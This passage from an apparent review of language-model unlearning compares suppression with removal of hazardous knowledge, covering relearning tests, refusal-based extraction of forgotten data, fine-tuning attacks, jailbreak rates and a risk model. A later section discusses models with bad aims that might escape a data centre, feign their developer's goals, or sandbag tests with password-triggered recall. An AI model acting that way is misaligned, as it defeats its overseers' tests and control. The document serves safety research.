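where $T_g\theta$ runs over the equivalent rewritings of the released weights. This is the step in the argument that applies to real models, since the one-weight example is only there to show how low the minimum can go.

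The effect was demonstrated on a small module trained to sort news articles into four topics, attached to a frozen language model with 160 million weights. Every version of the module started with the same output for all inputs, and the versions differed only in the scale $s$ of one internal matrix. At full scale, the module reached 70% accuracy after a median of one step. At a fiftieth of that scale it took 306 steps, and at much smaller scales it did not reach 70% within 500 steps. The slow versions were not resistant to training, however, because multiplying the learning rate by $1/s^2$ reproduces the fast run exactly. At a fiftieth of the scale, that means a learning rate 2,500 times higher.

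Rosati and colleagues unlearned two of four news topics in BERT-Tiny, a very small language model. Recovery then took 252 steps on average, compared with 75 for a control model never trained on those topics. Rewriting the weights of one unlearned model without changing its outputs cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25, so a tester who saw only the slow recovery might have wrongly concluded that unlearning had worked at least as well as removal. The comparison is rough, because the rewriting used a single run, the control had lower accuracy on the retained topics (34% against 96%), and nobody rewrote the control to see whether it would also learn faster.

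The paper also shows that if a model's gradients stay large enough in the directions that matter throughout fine-tuning, the loss falls by at least a fixed proportion at every step, which limits how long an attack can take to recover the knowledge. Developers instead need a limit on how much progress any allowed attacker can make. Rosati and colleagues leave that as an open problem, partly because the relevant quantities change as the network learns.

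### The Deep Ignorance checkpoints

Rosati and colleagues then tested their argument on two of the 6.9-billion-weight models that O'Brien and colleagues had released, the unfiltered one and the one with the strong filter. They fine-tuned each on 1,172 of WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates and held out 100 questions for testing. They ran both models as released, plus a rewritten version of the filtered model that learns faster and a rewritten version of the unfiltered model that learns more slowly. Neither rewriting changed what the model outputs before fine-tuning. The table gives averages over three runs, except in the first results column, which gives the median number of updates before accuracy on the training questions first reached 60%.

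| Model | Updates to 60% | Training questions, at end | Held-out questions, at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower rewriting | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered, as released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster rewriting | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The rewriting closed the gap on the training questions and more than half of the gap on the held-out questions, where the filtered model remained six points behind.

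In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues call the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured "simply artifacts of the parameterization", and say that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Later, they write more cautiously that the conclusion "concerns these runs and budget". They describe the theory as a limit on what information alone can certify, and do not deny that filtering and unlearning can be useful.

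The experiment supports the later version better. By the paper's own argument, a comparison of two models' resistance should use the fastest form of each, but Rosati and colleagues never ran a faster rewriting of the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model might have gained as much from one as the filtered model did, which would have restored the gap. The experiment also used a single learning rate, so it is unclear how much an ordinary search over learning rates would have changed the ranking without any rewriting.

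The held-out scores are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about the remaining six points in either direction. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of about five points from chance alone, and the three runs shared the same questions, so repeating them does not remove this error. What the models learned is also uncertain. Rosati and colleagues kept the questions that O'Brien and colleagues had dropped as answerable from the options alone, and the filtered model as released ended at 45.3%, about what always picking the longest answer would score. Feng and colleagues' warning that fine-tuning on questions can teach a model how the questions work also applies here.

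The two teams also ran very different attacks. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for 10,000 steps, while the other team ran 293 updates on short questions, which is weak evidence of how the filtered models behave over the longer run.

The slowed version of the unfiltered model is the more damaging result for the usual reading of relearning tests. It had trained on all the material about biological weapons, and before fine-tuning its outputs matched those of the ordinary unfiltered model, yet it relearned more slowly than the filtered model. A tester with only the relearning curves could have mistaken it for the model that had never seen the material. Slow relearning, even slower than an oracle's, is therefore weak evidence of removal until someone has looked for rewritings of both models that relearn faster and fine-tuned them long enough to see whether the gap returns.

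## What suppression is worth when the weights stay private

Relearning tests measure what someone can do with a copy of the weights, which customers of a closed-weight model don't have. They can send prompts, and submit training data if the developer sells fine-tuning, but the developer chooses the optimiser and decides which weights to serve afterwards. Customers cannot apply the weight rewritings that sped up relearning in Rosati and colleagues' experiments. Suppression may therefore be worth more for closed-weight models than its record against open-weight attackers suggests.

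Suppressed knowledge can still come back in four ways. A user may find a prompt that draws it out, or a customer may restore it through the fine-tuning service. The weights may get out, either through theft or because the developer later publishes them. The developer may also undo its own unlearning by training the model further.

### Prompting

Suppression helps most against prompting. In O'Brien and colleagues' prompt-only tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering the material out of pretraining.

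*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* matches each threat to the depth of unlearning it requires. Suppression is enough for copyrighted text, where the concern is that a user will get the model to reproduce a passage. Hazardous knowledge needs what the survey calls true forgetting, where the model matches one trained without the material, because attackers range from casual users to people who hold the weights. A closed developer can disregard attackers who hold the weights for as long as nobody else has them. But it still faces users who will search systematically for a prompt that elicits the knowledge, and the survey rates suppression as insufficient against them too.

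Some leaks happen without an attacker. A model's probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Suppose a model gives a forbidden sentence a probability of 0.6, a paraphrase of it 0.2 and everything else 0.2. If unlearning cuts the forbidden sentence to zero and the rest keep their proportions, the paraphrase rises to 0.5. The survey describes this "squeezing effect" in negative preference optimisation, and a test for only the original wording would miss it.

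### What a refusal gives away

Suppression can also reveal information that the model never prints. Suppose a clinical assistant answers questions about a patient freely but refuses when someone asks about the patient and HIV treatment. The refusal alone suggests what the developer wanted to hide. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) showed that an outsider can exploit this kind of leak systematically. The outsider sees only the model's text replies and has some questions from outside the forget set, but has no access to the forget set itself, the weights or the original model.

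The tests covered three unlearning methods, three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and three synthetic benchmarks. In the main tests, each model had unlearned facts about one invented person or organisation, or about a pair of them. The outsider identified the right target in every run and reconstructed 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions on average, depending on the benchmark. Between a third and two-fifths of the reconstructed questions were false alarms.

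The usual measures of forgetting did not show how much the outsider could recover. On one benchmark, after negative preference optimisation, the model's replies shared no words with the suppressed answers, yet the outsider still recovered 96% of the questions. The outsider recovered least, 78% on average, with the method that steers the model towards the state it is in when it lacks the relevant knowledge. The averages for the other two methods were 94% and 97%.

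An odd refusal stands out more when a model has unlearned only one thing, so it may be harder to tell what a model has unlearned after thousands of deletion requests. The finding also matters more for privacy than for weapons. Anyone can guess that a developer has suppressed parts of virology, so a refusal on that subject reveals little. After a deletion request, the link between a name and a subject may be the whole secret, and a refusal could reveal it. An oracle model would avoid the problem because it would treat the question like any other it couldn't answer.

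### A fine-tuning service

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, give the most useful evidence on fine-tuning services. Their method, K-FADE, starts by estimating how much the model's answers on retained text would change if the weights moved slightly. For a small move $\delta$, the change is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top G\,\delta$, where $G$ is a matrix estimated from the retained text. The method then takes a few large steps

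$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, G^{-1} \nabla F(\theta)$$

where $F$ rises as the model becomes worse at the forget text. Suppose two weights matter equally for forgetting, but the retained text is 100 times more sensitive to the first. Dividing by $G$ makes the first weight move a hundredth as far as the second. The full matrix for a language model would be impossibly large, so K-FADE uses a compact approximation.

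Eight of these steps lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3% to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, while MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. On 30,000 ordinary instructions, the average divergence from the original model's answers was 0.029 per token, compared with 0.053 for RMU.

Fine-tuning largely undid this. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned models that had been unlearned with K-FADE, RMU and a third method, and after 200 steps the models had regained nearly all their lost biology accuracy. Ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to restore the models from the two older methods to their original scores, just as it had undone circuit breaking in O'Brien and colleagues' tests. K-FADE held up best against that text but not against harmless biology papers.

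The provider can respond, however, because it still has the weights. It saves the difference between the unlearned model and the reference model, and adds it to whatever the customer's fine-tuning produces:

$$\theta_{\text{served}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + (\theta_{\text{unlearned}} - \theta_{\text{ref}})$$

This takes one addition per changed weight and no training. It restored part of the suppression even in models fine-tuned directly on forget-set text. K-FADE's saved update worked better than those of the other two methods.

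If unlearning lowers a weight by 3 units and a customer's training raises it by 2.8, adding the saved change again puts it 3.2 below where it started. The provider can always make the last change to private weights, whereas an attacker can do so once the weights are published. Reapplying the update should work less well if fine-tuning stores the knowledge in weights the update doesn't change, which is possible because K-FADE's update in this experiment changed only parts of layers 3 to 6. The attacks also used a single learning rate, and none of the simulated customers planned for the update. So the result shows that a provider can recover some suppression with almost no extra computation, but not that a determined customer would fail. McKinney and colleagues say that the method does not protect open-weight models.

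### Escaped weights and the developer's own training

Suppression is worth very little once the weights become public. In one evaluation that *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* cites, researchers intervened on an unlearned model's activations, without changing its weights, and brought its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

A developer who plans to publish a model later can't rely on suppression in the meantime either. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) reports that models with suppressed outputs could still acquire the forbidden material in later fine-tuning, though they ended with lower scores. Its explanation is that a low probability for an answer doesn't imply a small gradient towards it, even when the later training uses exactly the text the developer suppressed. The two-weight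 example showed this at $(0,1)$, where the output was zero but the gradient was large.

Developers keep training models after release, and *Rethinking Benign Relearning* found that harmless data can undo unlearning. This is an easier problem than a deliberate attack, since nobody is trying to bring the knowledge back. The developer can re-test the model after every update and reapply the saved change if the knowledge has returned.

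Compression needs the same check. Developers often compress a model before serving it, and the forum post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* reports a case where this undid the unlearning and left the model useful. The post links this to the size of the weight changes. SimNPO changed the weights three to four times as much as RMU did and survived rounding to four bits relatively well. If the compressed model stores each weight to the nearest 0.01, a change of 0.00005 alters the stored value of only about one weight in 200, so rounding erases most of the edit. Developers should therefore test the compressed model they will serve, since passing the test before compression proves little.

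### What refusal training and classifiers already do

Developers that keep their weights private already train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers, separate models that read prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. To be useful, suppression has to add protection beyond these. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), Fabien Roger wrote that the unlearning techniques of the time were "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

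In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) compared refusal training with unlearning on four small models that already had some safety training. They fine-tuned each model on medical instructions, either alone or with a safety method. The refusal training was direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. Ordinary unlearning lowered the probability the model assigned to 40,000 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that got an unsafe answer when wrapped in one of 20 kinds of jailbreak not seen in training.

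| Model | Untouched | Medical training only | With refusal training | With ordinary unlearning | With exclusive unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.5 | 48.6 | 6.7 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.1 | 60.3 | 3.5 | 25.5 | 0.1 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 14.2 | 39.2 | 20.8 | 22.5 | 0.0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 29.2 | 45.9 | 28.6 | 42.1 | 0.3 |

Ordinary unlearning eliminated unsafe answers to the same questions asked plainly, but refusal training withstood jailbreaks better on all four models. In this test, unlearning from a list of harmful examples did mostly the same job as refusal training, but less well. The test targeted many kinds of harmful answers, and unlearning has a better record against prompts when the target is a body of knowledge such as virology. The medical training alone also made three of the four models much easier to jailbreak, so harmless fine-tuning weakens refusals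 just as it weakens unlearning.

Exclusive unlearning, the paper's own method, reverses the usual approach by making the model's predictions nearly uniform on everything it would ordinarily write and protecting only the medical material. This stops almost every jailbreak, but the model is no longer general-purpose. The finished system also checks whether the model's predictions are close to uniform and, if they are, returns a fixed refusal. In effect, unlearning gives the model a built-in classifier that flags anything outside medicine.

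A separate classifier has two advantages over suppression. A customer's fine-tuning can't weaken it, because it sits outside the model, and the developer can update it without changing the weights. Suppression's advantage is that it acts on the model that writes the answer. A user might disguise a request well enough to fool a classifier, but the model still has to interpret the request, and disrupted knowledge may prevent it from doing so.

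How much suppression adds to a classifier depends on whether they fail on the same requests. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous requests and a suppressed model answers 20% of them usefully. If the failures are independent, 1% get past both. If the phrasings that get past the classifier also get around the suppression, nearly 5% do. Developers often train both on similar examples of dangerous text, so some overlap is likely, and they can measure it by testing the two together.

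A commenter on Roger's post suggested that misuse was a matter of security and authentication. Roger replied that a provider almost never knows whether an account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that insiders can misuse models too. He thinks this is why developers rely on monitoring and refusals, which he calls far from bulletproof.

### When the model itself is the threat

Roger argues for removal mainly because it would limit the harm a model could do if it had bad aims of its own, not only the harm people could do by misusing it. A model that knows no biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities it knew about were fake, it would struggle to break out of a data centre, since trying a fake one could get it caught. A model would also find it harder to plan if it didn't know who runs the laboratory or what countermeasures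 people have devised.

He sorts the knowledge worth removing by how hard it would be to rediscover. Virology and facts about the model's own situation are very hard to work out from scratch, so removing them should help even if nobody can follow the model's reasoning. A capable model could probably reinvent known persuasion strategies or the idea of pretending to share its developer's goals, so removing these helps mainly if someone monitors the model's written reasoning, where the reinvention would show. Models that work on defences would need to keep the relevant knowledge, so he imagines a developer producing variants of one model that know different things.

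Lee makes a similar argument in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*. His example is a model that secretly aims to infiltrate AI safety research. If it robustly lacks details of where researchers hold discussions or what test environments look like, the damage it can do is "bounded by its ignorance". It might work out some of this by reasoning, but that would be easier to catch as long as models reason in ordinary language. He calls this an inability argument and sees it as one layer of defence among several.

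In the same essay he concedes that suppression may be enough, depending on the threat model and the severity of the risk. He objects to relying on it against a determined adversary.

Whether suppression is enough for the inability argument depends on what the unlearning did. If it scrambles the processing of a subject, as RMU does, a model with bad aims can't just decide to use the knowledge, because its own reasoning passes through the scrambled layers. If it only trained the model to decline, the model might be able to stop declining. Either way, the knowledge is still in the weights, and a model that helps run its developer's training jobs could in principle restore access to it, which removal would prevent.

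Testing for this is hard, because a model with bad aims might deliberately do badly on the test. Roger expects fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others to be fairly robust to such deliberate failure, since fine-tuning pushes the model to try. He worries about a model that forgets a subject on most prompts but recalls it when the prompt contains a password. If developers ever learned to make models resist fine-tuning, such a model could pass the test with the knowledge intact.

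He also notes that removal doesn't stop a model from putting permitted knowledge to a forbidden use, such as using the skills needed for a student hacking exercise to help a criminal. It also doesn't stop a model from rediscovering the removed knowledge or reading it in a prompt. He expects this second problem to grow as models improve, so he doesn't think removal would contain a radically superintelligent system.

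### A hypothetical comparison

The figures in this example are invented, and only the way they combine matters. Suppose a developer sells access to a closed model that already has refusal training and classifiers, and wants to know the chance that someone gets seriously dangerous help from it within a year. If the routes are independent, the total risk is

$$1 - \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the chance that route $i$ succeeds.

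| Route | No unlearning | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for what the model knows | 7% | 3% | 1% |
| Prompting with documents the user supplies | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Fine-tuning service | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| Stolen or published weights | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Developer's later training undoes suppression | – | 1% | – |
| **Total** | **16.0%** | **9.6%** | **4.9%** |

Suppression halves the risk from supplied documents because circuit breaking partly stopped models from using them, while filtered models could use them freely. The 2% for fine-tuning assumes that the provider reapplies the unlearning update. Suppression doesn't reduce the risk from stolen weights. Removal does, because a thief would have to teach the model the subject, which the example gives a one-in-three chance of success. The last route assumes a 20% chance that later training undoes the suppression unnoticed,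 which would bring back the five points of prompting risk that suppression had taken away.

Changing one assumption at a time gives these totals:

| Changed assumption | No unlearning | Suppression | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights never get out | 13.4% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Weights get out with 30% probability | 39.4% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| Provider doesn't reapply the update | 16.0% | 12.4% | 4.9% |
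| Supplied documents succeed 20% of the time without suppression, 10% with it | 31.4% | 19.3% | 22.4% |

The more likely the weights are to get out, the less suppression achieves compared with removal. If they never get out, suppression reduces the developer's exposure about 70% as much as removal would. If there is a 30% chance that they do, suppression reduces exposure less than a fifth as much as removal would, and the developer is nearly as exposed as if it had done nothing.

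Removal stops being the best option once supplying documents to the model succeeds more than about 13% of the time without suppression, because a model that lacks the knowledge can still read it in the documents. A developer could apply both removal and suppression, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they added circuit breaking to filtered models.

Suppression can also be worse than no unlearning if the developer mistakes it for removal and relaxes its classifiers. With the other figures unchanged, the total risk passes 16% once the risk from prompting the model for what it knows rises from 3% to about 10%.

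The calculation overstates the value of suppression in two ways. It counts every successful attack as equally harmful, although a thief can use stolen weights indefinitely and unmonitored. It also treats the routes as independent, although a group that fails with prompts may try the fine-tuning service and then theft. The more attackers switch routes, the more the total depends on the routes that suppression leaves open.
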